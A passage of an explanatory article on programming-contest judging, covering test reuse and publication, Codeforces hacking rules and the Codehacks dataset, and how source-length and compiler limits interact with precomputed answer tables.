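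The word "equivalent" is just as open to argument. The rule gives a new random seed as an example, but tests that judges write by hand have no seed. The smallest input for counting primes is always n = 1, so any equivalent set must include it too. If the judges kept four such tests and redrew only the other 16, the fitted table would pass about four of the 20 tests instead of almost none.

A new seed also preserves any weakness in the generator. The program that scored 70 points on the IOI task Rectangle, where almost all the tests had heaps of similar size, would probably score about the same on new tests from the same generator, but much lower on positions drawn evenly from all those the statement allowed. If a contestant had discovered this pattern through feedback and relied on it, Łącki's tolerance for knowingly incomplete programs would not apply, because the pattern came from the test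 data. Yet the program would solve just as many tests after a change of seed, and would not count as cheating under the rule as worded.

Łącki acknowledges that the rule is deliberately unspecific, and the committee may depart from its own policies in exceptional cases. This can work at a contest with a few hundred contestants, where people can read the suspicious programs.

### What happens to the tests after the contest

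After each contest day, the IOI gives contestants and team leaders access to its tests in the competition area so they can check the scores. A team leader who finds an error can appeal. If the committee then regrades a task for everyone, scores can go down as well as up.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, used to put its tests in a public Dropbox folder. Contestants evidently valued them, since users kept asking for missing tests from particular contests under a post about the folder by rng_58 of AtCoder. AtCoder suspended publication in December 2024. According to its *Suspension of Test Case Publication*, some users had used the tests in ways AtCoder hadn't expected, such as copying its judging system to other environments.

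AtCoder now advertises complete test sets and checkers, which it describes as non-public, for more than 5,000 problems, and invites companies to join a waiting list. To help keep its contests free, it was also due to begin licensing contestants' programs to AI companies in August 2026, unless the contestants opted out.

Codeforces shows the tests in its judging reports but cuts off the large ones. When Mirzayanov introduced these reports some 15 years ago, he promised to release downloadable archives of the full tests later. He also prohibited other public judges from using Codeforces tests, because the site puts great effort into preparing its problems. Contestants are still asking for the full tests. In *A kind request to Codeforces*, captainkhan (April 2026) described failing the 441st of about 9,260 cases in a test file. The site showed the expected answer and the program's answer, but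 not the input for that case.

Hiding part of a test file doesn't fully protect it if people can still submit programs to old problems and see some of the output. Artin_Zer0 posted a program that skips to a chosen case and prints its input instead of an answer, so that the hidden data appears in the judging report. People can also use the tests without seeing them. *AetherCode* (2025), which introduces a set of contest problems for evaluating language models, notes that some similar projects submit the models' programs to Codeforces and use its verdicts, although Codeforces prohibits automated access to its judge.

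Once tests are public, passing them is much weaker evidence that a program is correct, because anyone can write a table of their answers. A judge who wants to reuse the problem needs new tests. Changing the seed replaces the random tests, but somebody has to rewrite each handmade one.

New tests don't help against contestants who already know the solution. A correct program copied from an earlier contest works on every valid input, so it passes new tests too. Contests meant to measure problem solving therefore need new problems as well. Verhoeff and colleagues ask for every ICPC problem to be original in some respect, partly so that no team gains an unfair advantage by having seen it before.

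## Adding tests by letting contestants attack each other's programs

Judges write their tests before the contest, so they have to guess which mistakes contestants will make. Codeforces also collects tests from contestants, who can read some of their rivals' programs during a round and submit inputs, called hacks, meant to make those programs fail.

### One hack from start to finish

Suppose Codeforces set the prime-counting problem in a two-hour round for 500 points, and none of the pretests was the square of a prime. Ana submits the correct sieve, and Ben submits the one with the mistyped `<`. Under Mirzayanov's default rules, a hack would go like this:

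1. Before the round, the site randomly divides the contestants into rooms of about 40 people. Ana and Ben happen to share a room.
2. Both programs pass the pretests, so Ana and Ben get provisional points.
3. Ana locks the problem. She can no longer submit a new version, but she can now open the programs that others in her room have submitted for it.
4. She notices Ben's `<` and submits n = 25. If she needed a very long input, she could submit a generator instead, as long as it wrote the same input every time.
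5. The site runs the input validator. If Ana had typed 10,001 by mistake, the site would have ignored the attempt and taken no points.
6. The site runs Ben's program on 25. It prints 10, and the correct answer is 9.
7. Ana gains 100 points, and Ben loses his points for the problem. If his program had printed 9, Ana would have lost 50 points.

Ben gets a message about the hack but doesn't see the input. Unless he has locked the problem too, he can correct his program and resubmit it, and the new version has to pass Ana's test as well as the pretests. The problem's value drops by 2 points a minute, and Ben loses another 50 points for each earlier attempt. If he submits a correct program 40 minutes into the round, he gets 500 − 80 − 50 = 370 points. A contestant in another room with the same bug may not learn of it until the system tests, when it is too late to fix, and get no points for the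 problem.

If a hack succeeds with probability p, it changes the attacker's score on average by

$$100p - 50(1 - p) = 150p - 50$$

points. This is zero when p = 1/3, so an attempt is worth making if the attacker is more than one-third sure of success. At even odds the average gain is 25 points.

The formula leaves out the time Ana spends reading and the points she may lose by locking. If she had a 5% chance of later finding a bug in her own program and saving 400 points, locking loses her 20 points on average. But one successful attack earns as many points as solving this problem 50 minutes sooner.

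The 50-point penalty discourages guessing. If there were no penalty, Ana could try a few awkward inputs on every program in the room without reading any of them. One commenter defended the penalty for this reason when Codeforces published the first version of the rules.

The idea came from Topcoder, an older contest site, where contestants attacked each other's programs in a separate "challenge phase". Mirzayanov chose the word "hack" because "challenge" translates badly into Russian and Topcoder might have wanted to keep the term for itself. He also let contestants attack while they were still solving problems, which some early commenters disliked. One predicted that few people would hack, because it would take time away from solving and they would have to lock their own programs first. Another pointed to the winner of a trial round, who had started hacking only after submitting all three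 of his solutions.

### What an attacker can find by reading the code

Random tests, including a fresh-test check, would probably miss Ben's mistake. Ana needs only one test because she can see what is wrong, whereas judges have to think of each mistake in advance.

In one problem from Codeforces Global Round 19, the answer was "NO" unless n was a Fibonacci number (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). A contestant called Geothermal wrote a program that printed "NO" for other values of n but then failed to stop. The pretests included none of these other values. According to a commenter, the problem setters had not thought of testing one until somebody submitted it as a hack during the round. Geothermal's program then failed the system tests.

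Reading the code also helps an attacker when a program has two weaknesses that are harmless separately. Suppose a test file can hold up to 10,000 lists with 300,000 numbers in total, and the time limit is two seconds. A program wastes a little time at the start of every list and handles long lists slowly. It takes 1.8 seconds on the judges' test with 10,000 short lists and 0.6 seconds on their test with one long list, so it passes both. An attacker who reads the code can combine the two by submitting a test with 9,999 lists of one number each and one list of 290,001 numbers, and the program runs out of time.

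A program fitted to the pretests is easy to hack. If Ben had learned the pretest inputs and stored only their answers, Ana would see a short list of special cases and could break the program with almost any other n. One commenter under Geothermal's post suggested that authors publish a script that generates all the pretests. Someone objected in a reply that contestants would hardcode the answers, and that such programs would be so easy to hack that hacking would count for too much. Someone who couldn't solve a problem might submit a hardcoded program, lock the problem and collect points by hacking others who had done the same.

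A correct table of all 10,000 answers is safe from hacks. If one entry were wrong, Ana would be unlikely to find it by reading the table. She would have to compare the table with the output of her own sieve, and during a round she may copy the table only by retyping it.

### Keeping programs readable

Contestants need to read each other's code to hack it, so Mirzayanov's rules for Codeforces forbid them to obfuscate their code, that is, to use any special technique to make a program or its method hard to follow. Otherwise a contestant could protect a wrong program by disguising it.

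Contestants see each other's code as an image. They may retype it by hand to run it on their own computers, but the rules forbid extracting it with text-recognition software or other tools. This ban makes it harder to attack a whole room automatically. By 2024, however, djm03178 thought that text recognition had become so good, and its use so hard to detect, that the ban disadvantaged only honest contestants.

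It isn't always clear whether a defence against attacks counts as obfuscation. In a comment on the rules, one contestant asked whether a program could derive its random numbers from a string of more than 1,000 arbitrary characters, so that nobody would have time to retype the string and predict the numbers. Another user thought this was fine because the program would still be easy to understand. Years later, someone asked whether there had ever been an official answer, and got no reply.

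### Hacks after the round

Codeforces groups most of its rounds into four divisions by contestants' ratings, with the strongest in Division 1. Contestants hack during the main rounds, which are for Divisions 1 and 2. Division 3, Division 4 and Educational rounds have an open hacking period afterwards instead. A third kind of hack, uphacking, adds tests to old problems without changing the contest results. djm03178's scoring guide and Mirzayanov's 2019 announcement of uphacking describe the differences:

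| | During a round | Open hacking | Uphacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | While contestants are solving | For 12 hours after the round | For a week after almost any contest |
| Who can attack | Contestants in the same room who have locked the problem | Anyone, including people who did not compete | Users with the rank of Candidate Master or higher |
| Points | 100 for a success, −50 for a failure | None | None |
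| Effect on the result | The program loses its points | The program loses its "accepted" verdict | None |
| Who faces the new test | The author of that program, and often everyone in the system tests | Everyone whose program is still accepted | People who submit to the problem later |

Open hacking also lets attackers copy code. The April 2026 announcement of *Educational Codeforces Round 189* told contestants that they could copy any solution and test it locally. In such a round, Ana could test a 10,000-entry table on every allowed input and find even a single wrong answer in minutes.

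Before uphacking, contestants asked for extra tests in the comments after a round, and the authors or coordinators added them by hand. The site now adds them automatically. Each test stays with the problem, so Mirzayanov forbade users to attack programs that contain deliberate mistakes. He also limited uphacking to strong contestants because he worried about misuse. The site allows only one successful uphack per program.

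Because of uphacking, the tests for an old problem can be harder than those in the original round. One user complained that a program accepted in the round got "wrong answer" when they resubmitted it in a virtual contest, where people attempt an old round under its original time limit.

### Which hacks become tests for everyone

When a hack succeeds during a round, its test is added to the pretests of the contestant whose program it broke. It isn't always added to the system tests, although many contestants expect it to be, so that everyone with the same bug fails.

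In *Codeforces Round 996's System Test has something wrong* (January 2025), ShirayukiNoa reported an accepted program that would have failed on ShirayukiNoa's own successful hack. The same month, djm03178 complained about another round, where about 30 people had hacked programs for problem B. The 23 system tests included the 10 pretests, so at most 13 could have come from hacks. The organisers included only one of djm03178's four hacks, and about 300 programs passed every earlier test but failed that one. Nobody knows how many more would have failed on the omitted hacks.

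djm03178 could find no rule that guaranteed inclusion. One reason to leave hacks out is that every extra test slows down system testing. But many tests can share one file, and djm03178 pointed to an earlier round where the organisers had combined a large number of hacks in this way.

Organisers sometimes leave hacks out of the final tests by mistake. In August 2025, djm03178 noticed that six hacks from a round were in the tests for practice submissions but not in those that decided the results. An organiser had added the hacks but forgotten to rebuild the test package before starting the system tests. The organiser apologised, corrected the mistake and said the ratings would be updated.

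Tests created after a round can also go missing. In a comment under Mirzayanov's announcement, a user said that the tests for a 2023 Division 3 round included its uphacks but not its open hacks, and that the tests for a Division 4 round didn't include its uphacks either.

### The Codehacks dataset

*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects 288,617 successful hacks on 5,578 problems, taken from the public Codeforces API. In November 2024 the API listed 1,928 contests, and people had attempted just over a million hacks across 1,647 of them. The API replaces part of each long input with dots, so Hort and Moonen had to drop 104,765 of the 393,382 successful hacks.

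The dataset's problem statements come from Codeforces and were collected with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically. Codeforces doesn't permit crawlers to download contestants' programs, so the hacked programs had to come from an older collection from 2018, which contained 2,196 of them. For most of the hacks, the dataset therefore includes the input that broke a program but not the program.

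Hort and Moonen put the success rate at 42.1%, though their own counts give 39.2%. The validators rejected 15.4% of the attempts as invalid, and another 39.2% failed to break their target. Counting only the attempts that succeeded or failed to break their target, about half succeeded by either figure, well above the break-even rate of one in three. People mostly attack when they think they have found a bug, so this rate doesn't justify attacking programs at random. The total also includes contests that don't penalize failed attempts.

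Hort and Moonen warn that the hacks in the dataset depend on the quality of the original tests. Even an obvious input could succeed as a hack if a problem had few tests, while a problem with excellent tests may have no successful hacks and so be missing from the dataset. Easier problems have more hacks, perhaps because Codeforces has more easy problems or because the people who solve them make more mistakes.

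Dropping the long inputs probably also skews the dataset. Making a program exceed the time limit often requires an input of the maximum size, so many of the missing hacks are likely attacks on slow programs.

For comparison, Hort and Moonen cite a study of AtCoder by Liu and colleagues, who generated random tests for 939 problems. For 43.1% of these problems, they found wrong programs that the judge had accepted. Random tests can find many mistakes without anyone reading the code, but they won't often find one like Ben's. Hort and Moonen hope that language models trained on the dataset will learn to write more targeted tests.

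### Should hacks earn points?

In 2024, the contestant Um_nik called for an end to hacking during rounds. Um_nik thought that almost all successful hacks happened when the problem setters had missed a popular wrong solution, but admitted to having done no research on this. In Um_nik's example, each room has 12 to 18 programs with the same bug, and the first contestant to attack them can gain 1,200 to 1,800 points. That is more than many problems are worth, and the total depends on who happens to be in the room.

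Some experienced hackers disagreed about what they were finding. One replied that most of their recent targets had been chaotic or plainly too slow. An easy Division 2 problem might have only four to six pretests, with perhaps one of maximum size, so slow programs could get through. Another commenter, who had written rounds, blamed the problem setters and named two old rounds in which hacks had been interesting without deciding the result. Hacking still depends partly on luck, even if every hack requires skill, because a contestant can't use that skill in a room without wrong programs.

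Many of the other complaints concern hash tables, a standard way to store data for fast lookup. The program calculates a slot number from each item, for example the remainder after dividing by 200,003, and looks only in that slot. This is fast if the items are spread across many slots. But an attacker who knows the formula can submit 100,000 different multiples of 200,003, which all go into slot 0. The program must then compare each new item with all the earlier ones, about 5 billion comparisons in total.

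The standard hash tables in C++ and Python use public formulas, so an attacker can prepare such an input once and use it against many programs. One commenter under Um_nik's post estimated that these attacks made up 90% of the hacks in Division 3 and Educational rounds. *Automated hacking in prolonged hacking phase*, a complaint from 2024, suggested that some users had tools to find vulnerable programs and attack them in bulk. It named djm03178, who made 51 successful hacks in one round, the last four within a minute.

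These hacks are a poor test of whether a contestant understood the problem, although defenders can point out that a program must be fast enough on every valid input. Contestants can protect themselves by including in the formula a random number chosen when the program starts, which an attacker can't predict from reading the code. Organisers who want to require this protection can put a hash-table attack in their own tests, where it affects everyone equally. One commenter suggested that Codeforces could instead make its standard C++ hash function random.

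Open hacking removes the luck of room assignment but lets people choose their targets. A commenter asked why tourist, one of the site's best-known contestants, should face more scrutiny than anyone else. Contestants can also improve their own rank by breaking the programs of people just above them. Supporters reply that the site eventually runs every accepted program on all the successful hacks, so everyone with a common bug fails. But the author of a program with a unique mistake loses points only if somebody reads that program, and people are more likely to read a famous contestant's code.

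Another worry was that contestants would stop discussing their solutions after a round, because describing an unusual method could attract an attack.

Hacking during a round also helps people cheat. In 2024, ace5 described how someone in the same room had locked problem B and could then read ace5's program. About 11 minutes later, several contestants whose earlier attempts looked completely different submitted almost exact copies of it. djm03178 says that people who distribute solutions prefer to leak someone else's because the original author may then get the blame.

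Contestants can also plant bugs for their friends to find. In April 2025, akshar_ posted a program from a Division 3 round that another account had hacked. The program printed nothing if one particular string came directly after another. Hacks in that round earned no points, but in a main round, a contestant could use this trick to give 100 points to a friend in the same room.

Some people fear that tests would get worse if hackers had no reward. A commenter on Um_nik's post replied that in-round hacks offered little reward anyway, and that Codeforces already pays authors to prepare strong tests. KAN, who coordinates rounds, gives the rate as 450 USDT (a digital currency tied to the US dollar) for a Division 2 round. Other commenters suggested rewarding hackers with "contribution", the site's measure of a user's help to the community. djm03178, who enjoys hacking, also wanted to end it during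 rounds and proposed one to three hours of open hacking after every rated round, with the best hackers named in the announcement.

### Pretests and hacks in 2026

Contestants can hack programs only if the pretests miss some mistakes, which Codeforces originally intended. Its first rules provided for two to ten pretests, typically without the largest inputs or special cases.

In *Weak pretests are a good thing*, -is-this-fft- (2022) argued that weak pretests discourage guessing. In one problem from 2020, a contestant only had to check whether the first number in a list was smaller than the last. Many people found this rule, but few could explain why it worked. If the pretests are strong, a contestant can submit a guess like this and learn at once whether it is right.

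Geothermal objected in 2023 that weak pretests mostly punish small slips, and that contestants can't tell in advance how carefully to check their work. Geothermal wanted authors to announce weak pretests, and proposed using all the system tests as pretests for problems that fewer than 100 people were likely to solve, since running them would put little load on the site.

By 2024, Codeforces had apparently gone further. A coordinator told Um_nik, who was preparing a Division 2 round, that pretests should be the same as system tests in every problem. Um_nik concluded that this was now site policy and found it strange that Codeforces had not announced it. One reply, apparently from someone on the Codeforces staff, promised changes soon.

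Since then, organisers have disabled hacks on many of the easier problems. djm03178 noticed this in late 2025 on the first four problems of some Division 2 rounds, and namespace_std soon wrote that most such problems were affected. In January 2026, -firefly- (2026) announced a round with no hacks on the first four problems in Division 2 or the first two in Division 1. In April, *Codeforces Round 1096 (Div. 2)* (wakanda-forever, 2026) had no hacks on the first five of its seven problems. The Educational round that month kept its 12 hours of open hacking.

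Codeforces doesn't seem to have published a general rule or an explanation. Mirzayanov's default rules still describe hacking, but organisers can change the rules for a round in its announcement. In *Codeforces needs a Better Rules Page*, pilliamw (2026) complained that the rules were spread over five blog posts, and challenged readers to find out what an open hacking phase was using only the site. KAN's page now lists Um_nik among the coordinators, who make the final decisions about the problems in each round.

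Contestants can still hack programs for the harder problems, but they have fewer to attack. A commenter under djm03178's post had solved the fifth problem with 20 minutes left and wanted to look for hacks, but nobody else in the room had solved it.

djm03178's main complaint is that organisers also disable uphacking on the easy problems, so their tests never improve. These problems attract the most submissions, and if the site has to run every test on every submission during the round, the authors can't include many. namespace_std gave an example of what gets through. In one accepted program, namespace_std had used a type of number that was too small for the values it had to store, and noticed the mistake immediately after submitting. The program passed every test, and with uphacking disabled nobody could add one that would make it fail.

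Using the same tests during the round and in final judging also removes a protection against programs fitted to those tests. If nobody can hack the problem either, a program that stores the pretest answers in a table will pass. The contestant would still have to extract those answers through verdicts during a round of two or three hours, which is very difficult if each test file contains a thousand cases.

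## Setting a source-length limit against precomputed tables

A complete table of correct answers passes every hidden test and survives every hack. Judges who want contestants to write an algorithm can limit the size of the source file so that the table is too long to submit.

A source-length limit only works against precomputed tables if the program can't get the table from somewhere else. The IOI forbids programs from accessing files directly. ICPC told teams at a 2025 regional contest in Japan that opening a file would count as a runtime error. Mirzayanov's default rules for Codeforces restrict programs to the input and output files named in the problem and ban them from using the network.

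### How much fits in a source file

The IOI accepts C++ files of up to 50 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). The Codeforces rules, which are about 13 years old, set a maximum of 64 kilobytes. ICPC's *Technical Notes* (2024) for the Hong Kong regional set the limit at 256 KiB, about five times the IOI's. ICPC's *Technical Notes* (2025) for the North America Championship apply the same limit to the total size of all submitted files, so a team can't get around it by splitting a table into several files.

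University judges vary more. A course judge at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) accepts only 10 KiB, while Czech Technical University's *Technical rules* for its contest allow 256 KB. Some systems let the problem's author choose the limit. Under SPOJ's *Tutorial for problem-setters*, the author sets a limit in bytes for each problem. The draft Kattis format also lets each problem set its own limit, with a typical default of 128 KiB.

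The ICPC, IOI and Codeforces documents don't explain their source-length limits, but *Problem format (manual ZIP)*, from the contest site omegaUp, describes the site's maximum source size as a way "to discourage hard-coded solutions". Other judges may have had the same purpose, or may just have wanted to protect their compilers from enormous files.

A length limit does little against tables that hold only the answers to the hidden tests. In a prime-counting problem, a table for 20 hidden inputs takes about 200 bytes, which every judge accepts. The limit blocks such a table only when the answers are long. If each of 100 hidden tests asked for 1,000 numbers, the stored answers would take hundreds of kilobytes.

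To see how large a complete table can be, suppose each answer is "yes" or "no" and so takes one bit. Source code can safely contain 95 printable characters, counting the space. With 64 of them, each character can store six bits, since 2^6 = 64. A 50 KiB file has 51,200 characters and can therefore hold

$$51{,}200 \times 6 = 307{,}200 \text{ answers},$$

minus a little for the program that reads them. A number up to a billion takes 30 bits, or five characters.

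| Judge | Longest source file | Yes/no answers | Numbers up to a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUM | 10 KiB | 61,440 | 2,048 |
| IOI | 50 KiB | 307,200 | 10,240 |
| Codeforces | 64 KiB | 393,216 | 13,107 |
| Kattis, typical default | 128 KiB | 786,432 | 26,214 |
| ICPC | 256 KiB | 1,572,864 | 52,428 |

Using all 95 characters would add nearly 10%. Chinese characters don't help, although there are thousands of them, because the judge counts bytes and each character takes three in the usual encoding.

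A list of a million yes/no answers takes 166,667 characters, so of these judges only ICPC would accept it. An author who relied on the typical Kattis default to block this table would lose that protection if an ICPC contest reused the problem. The Kattis draft tells authors to state any limit a problem needs, even if it equals the typical default.

The IOI limit is also less strict than it looks. Contestants keep their best result for each subtask, so they can submit a different program for each one, with its own 50 KiB table.

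### Small tables that fit everywhere

Chinese programmers call this technique dabiao (打表), roughly "making a table". The word also covers tables that a program fills in when it starts. FishWang (2025), in *【HDU】2136*, uses the word this way for a problem from Hangzhou Dianzi University's judge. Each line of input is a number below a million, and the program must print the position of its largest prime factor in the list of primes. A table computed before submission would take about 3 megabytes of source code, because the positions go up to 78,498 and need three characters each. The practical method is to run a sieve once when the program starts, store the results and look up the answer for each line.

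For other problems the complete table is tiny. One AtCoder problem gives a string and asks whether inserting any number of A's can turn it into AKIHABARA. The target contains four A's, and each may be present or missing in the input, so the answer is "yes" for 2^4 = 16 strings. AtCoder accepted a 223-byte Python program that lists all 16 and checks whether the input is among them. This program is correct for every input and arguably clearer than one that compares the strings letter by letter.

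AtCoder accepts plain text as a programming language. According to AtCoder's *ルール* ("Rules"), the judge runs such a submission with a command that just prints the file, so for a problem with no input, a contestant could submit the answer itself.

Small tables are more of a nuisance when each answer takes a long time to calculate. Suppose a problem asks in how many ways n queens can stand on an n × n chessboard without attacking each other, for n up to 13. A fast solution needs a carefully written search. But a contestant can write a slow search, leave it running while working on something else, and then submit one line:

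```python
print([1, 0, 0, 2, 10, 4, 40, 92, 352, 724, 2680, 14200, 73712][int(input()) - 1])
```

The time limit was meant to reject slow searches, but this contestant ran the slow search beforehand on a computer where the limit doesn't apply. No reasonable length limit would block the table, since it has only 13 numbers.

### Packing a longer table

When a table is too long, contestants can try to compress it. Take a different question about primes, "is n prime?", for n up to a million. Dividing n by every number up to 1,000 answers it quickly, so nobody needs a table here, but the example shows how compression works. This program stores six answers in each character:

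```python
table = r"\RRRP2RRPP2R..."    # 166,667 characters
n = int(input())
code = ord(table[n // 6]) - 48
print("yes" if code >> (n % 6) & 1 else "no")
```

The first character covers the numbers 0 to 5. Of these, 2, 3 and 5 are prime, so the program's author adds 2^2 + 2^3 + 2^5 = 44. The author then adds 48 to avoid characters that would cause trouble in source code, such as quotation marks. The result is 92, the code for a backslash. The next character covers 6 to 11, where 7 and 11 are prime, and the same calculation gives R.

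After the backslash, the table contains only the characters 0, 2, P and R. Any prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, because otherwise 2 or 3 would divide it, so only two numbers in each group of six can be prime. Storing two bits per group instead of six shrinks the table to 55,556 characters, which fits the Codeforces limit.

Leaving out the multiples of 5 as well shortens the table further. Only eight of every 30 consecutive numbers have no factor of 2, 3 or 5. Storing one bit for each of those takes 44,446 characters, so the table fits the IOI limit too. Leaving out the multiples of 7 reduces it to 38,096 characters.

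A contestant who continues with 11, 13 and so on, up to the last prime below 1,000, will have written the sieve of Eratosthenes. Every number that remains is then prime, so there is nothing left to store.

Each of these steps uses a fact about primes. General compression programs don't use such facts, but they can still find repeated patterns, and contestants may have access to such programs. The Python modules available at the Japanese ICPC regional included several that decompress data, such as `bz2`, `gzip` and `lzma`.

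Some tables can't be compressed enough by any method to fit a source limit. There are 2^1,000,000 possible tables of a million yes/no answers but fewer than 2^410,000 different files of up to 50 KiB, so most of those tables can't be produced by a program that short. Contest tables are unusual because they always have a short description. The judges' solution, perhaps a few kilobytes long, can calculate any entry within the time limit. The source limit rules out a plain list of answers, so the contestant has to find out how much of that description they need.

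Packing a table also makes the program hard to read. A contestant accused of breaking the Codeforces ban on obfuscation could reasonably reply that the aim was to save space. But a rival who opens the program during a hacking round sees only a long string of symbols, and can't tell by reading it whether the table covers every input or just the pretests.

### Storing one answer in a hundred thousand

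A program doesn't have to store every answer if it can quickly calculate the missing ones from stored answers nearby. If the prime-counting problem allowed n up to a billion, a full list of answers would take about 5 gigabytes. A sieve over the whole range would cross out numbers about 2.5 billion times, too many for a simple program to finish within a time limit of a second or two.

A checkpoint table divides the range into 10,000 blocks of 100,000 numbers and stores only how many primes each block contains. The largest count is 9,592, in the first block. Two characters can store numbers only up to 4,095, so each count takes three characters and the whole table takes 30,000 bytes. To answer a question, the program adds up the counts of the complete blocks below n, then sieves the remaining numbers up to n.

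```python
SIZE = 100_000
table = r"2Eh2381m=..."    # 10,000 counts, three characters each

def count(i):
    a, b, c = [ord(ch) - 48 for ch in table[3 * i : 3 * i + 3]]
    return a * 4096 + b * 64 + c

n = int(input())
start = n // SIZE * SIZE
total = sum(count(i) for i in range(n // SIZE))

prime = [True] * (n - start + 1)    # prime[i] is about the number start + i
for d in range(2, int(n ** 0.5) + 1):
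    first = max(d * d, (start + d - 1) // d * d)
    for m in range(first, n + 1, d):
        prime[m - start] = False
print(total + sum(prime[max(0, 2 - start):]))
```

For n = 250,000, the program reads the first two counts, 9,592 (stored as `2Eh`) and 8,392 (stored as `238`), which add up to 17,984. It then sieves the numbers from 200,000 to 250,000 and adds the number of primes it finds. Even for the largest inputs, it crosses out numbers only about a million times.

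The source is a little over 30,000 bytes, so it fits the IOI, Codeforces and ICPC limits. The IOI accepts only C++, but the same method works in C++. The program is correct for every n up to a billion and would pass the fresh-test check. The contestant has to run the full sieve once to make the table, but can do this on their own computer with no time limit.

A shorter table means more work at run time:

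| Block size | Blocks | Length of the table | Numbers to sieve per run, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 bytes | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 bytes | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 bytes | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 400 bytes | 10,000,000 |

A C++ program can sieve 10 million numbers in a fraction of a second, so a contestant needs only the 400-byte table. A judge could exclude that table by length alone only by setting a limit that many honest programs exceed.

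Knowing more mathematics also helps a contestant shrink the table. Near x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, so a formula predicts each block's count to within a few hundred. Storing only the difference from the prediction takes two characters per block, which cuts the table from 30,000 bytes to 20,000.

Whether a checkpoint table is an acceptable solution depends on what the problem is meant to test. Writing one takes a fair amount of algorithmic understanding, since the contestant has to know how to sieve a block without sieving everything below it and notice that counts of separate blocks add up. But if the judges chose a billion to make contestants use one of the faster methods that count primes without finding each one, the table defeats the purpose of the problem.

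The trick also works for finding the remainder when n! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n) is divided by 1,000,000,007, for n up to a billion. The obvious program does up to a billion multiplications. A program that stores the precomputed remainder after every 10 million multiplications needs only 100 numbers of five characters each and never does more than 10 million multiplications.

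### Designing problems that resist tables

Since a length limit is easy to get around in these cases, problem authors do better to consider tables when they choose the input. They can make a table useless in several ways, but each can fail if they apply it mechanically.

Extending the range is the simplest option. If n could be as large as 10^14 in the prime-counting problem, a table with 10,000 blocks would leave up to 10 billion numbers to sieve in a single run. Preparing the table would also be difficult, because contestants see the problem only when the five-hour contest starts, and an ordinary sieve over 10^14 numbers would take far longer than that.

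A large input range doesn't prevent the use of a precomputed table if the interesting inputs are rare. For example, a number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Only seven perfect numbers exist up to 10^18, so a program that stores those seven can correctly answer "is n perfect?" over the whole range.

Authors can also add another value to the input. In the factorial problem, the judges could include the prime to divide by. The stored remainders are valid only for 1,000,000,007, and a contestant would need a new set for each of the roughly 50 million primes below a billion. In the queens problem, the judges could mark some squares as blocked. A board with 13 rows has 169 squares, so there are 2^169 possible patterns of blocked squares, too many for the contestant's slow search to solve in advance.

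But the extra value helps only if the old table can't be used to solve the new problem. Suppose the judges ask for the number of primes between a and b instead of up to n, with both numbers up to 10,000. The number of possible inputs rises from 10,000 to about 50 million, but the original table still works, because the answer is the count up to b minus the count up to a − 1.

Asking many questions in one test works against checkpoint tables. If each file had 100,000 random values of n up to a billion, almost every one of the 10,000 blocks would contain at least one, so the program would have to sieve nearly the whole range, as it would without a table. With only 100 values, it would sieve at most 10 million numbers and finish easily. Asking more questions doesn't help against a complete table, which answers each one with a single lookup.

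All these changes make the problem harder for the judges too, since they need a solution that handles the new inputs within the time limit. They may decide the changes aren't worth the trouble, especially for an easy problem where building the table takes as much thought as finding the intended solution.

Precomputed tables are a concern mainly when the whole input is one or two numbers. In most contest problems, a typical input is a list of up to 100,000 numbers, a map or a long text, and nobody could store an answer for every possible input.

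### Letting the compiler build the table

A source-length limit applies to the code contestants write, but a short program can generate a large table. If the program generates the table when it starts, that time counts toward the time limit. In C++, however, a contestant can have the compiler build the table before the judge starts timing.

The keyword `constexpr` makes this possible. It marks a function that the compiler can run itself, storing only the result in the finished program. The following code builds the complete prime-counting table for n up to 10,000:

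```cpp
#include <array>
#include <iostream>
constexpr int N = 10000;

constexpr std::array<int, N + 1> build() {
    std::array<int, N + 1> composite{}, count{};
    for (int p = 2; p <= N; p++) {
        count[p] = count[p - 1] + !composite[p];
        if (!composite[p])
            for (int m = 2 * p; m <= N; m += p) composite[m] = 1;
    }
    return count;
}

constexpr auto answers = build();    // the compiler does this part

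int main() {
    int n;
    std::cin >> n;
    std::cout << answers[n] << "\n";
}
```

The program the judge runs contains all 10,000 answers and does a single lookup, but its source is about 500 bytes, compared with 41,500 bytes for the pasted list.

Codeforces user vulner_able (2025), in *binary file size limit for contests in cf /(c++)*, pointed out that C++ can in principle do any calculation during compilation, and asked whether contestants could use this to generate huge arrays. The user expected the trick to work on many problems and wanted to know the size limit.

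One obstacle is that GCC, the usual C++ compiler in contests, by default stops a `constexpr` calculation after about 33.5 million operations or 262,144 iterations of any one loop. If N were a million in the program above, crossing out the multiples of 2 alone would take almost 500,000 iterations, and compilation would fail. Contestants can get around the loop limit by splitting a long loop into shorter ones.

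The compile commands in AtCoder's rules effectively remove these restrictions for its newer versions of C++ by raising GCC's limits to 2,147,483,647. The command in IOI's *Grading Environment* for 2025 leaves the limits unchanged.

Judges also limit compilation time and memory. The IOI allows 10 seconds and 512 MiB, so contestants there gain little by moving work to the compiler, which carries out these calculations far more slowly than a finished program would. The Japanese ICPC regional allowed 30 seconds and 2 GB, but Python users couldn't carry anything over from compilation, because the judge used that step only to check the syntax and discarded the result. The typical defaults in the Kattis draft are 60 seconds and 2 GiB.

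A third restriction limits the size of the compiled program. *Compiled file is too large* (estoy-re-sebado, 2024) quotes a Codeforces error message giving the maximum as 33,554,432 bytes (32 MiB). Czech Technical University and TUM set their limits at about 5 megabytes. The IOI and the Japanese regional instead count the program's code towards the memory limit.

Caps on the size of the compiled file are much looser than the limits on source code. A table of the number of primes up to n, for every n up to a million, holds a million four-byte answers, or 4 megabytes. That is an eighth of what Codeforces allows, and it would fit under the 5-megabyte caps if the rest of the program were small. So the cap on the compiled file stops only very large tables, and the limits on compilation stop most of the tables that get blocked.

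Both kinds of limit can also reject honest programs. estoy-re-sebado's source was only about 1.2 kilobytes and did no heavy calculation during compilation, but the compiled file was 34,657,593 bytes. estoy-re-sebado didn't know why, and resubmitted the program with different compilers until one worked. A common cause of unexpectedly large compiled files is a large array with a nonzero starting value. The line `int a[10000000] = {1};` adds 40 million bytes to the compiled file because the compiler writes out the whole array, including the zeros after the first number.

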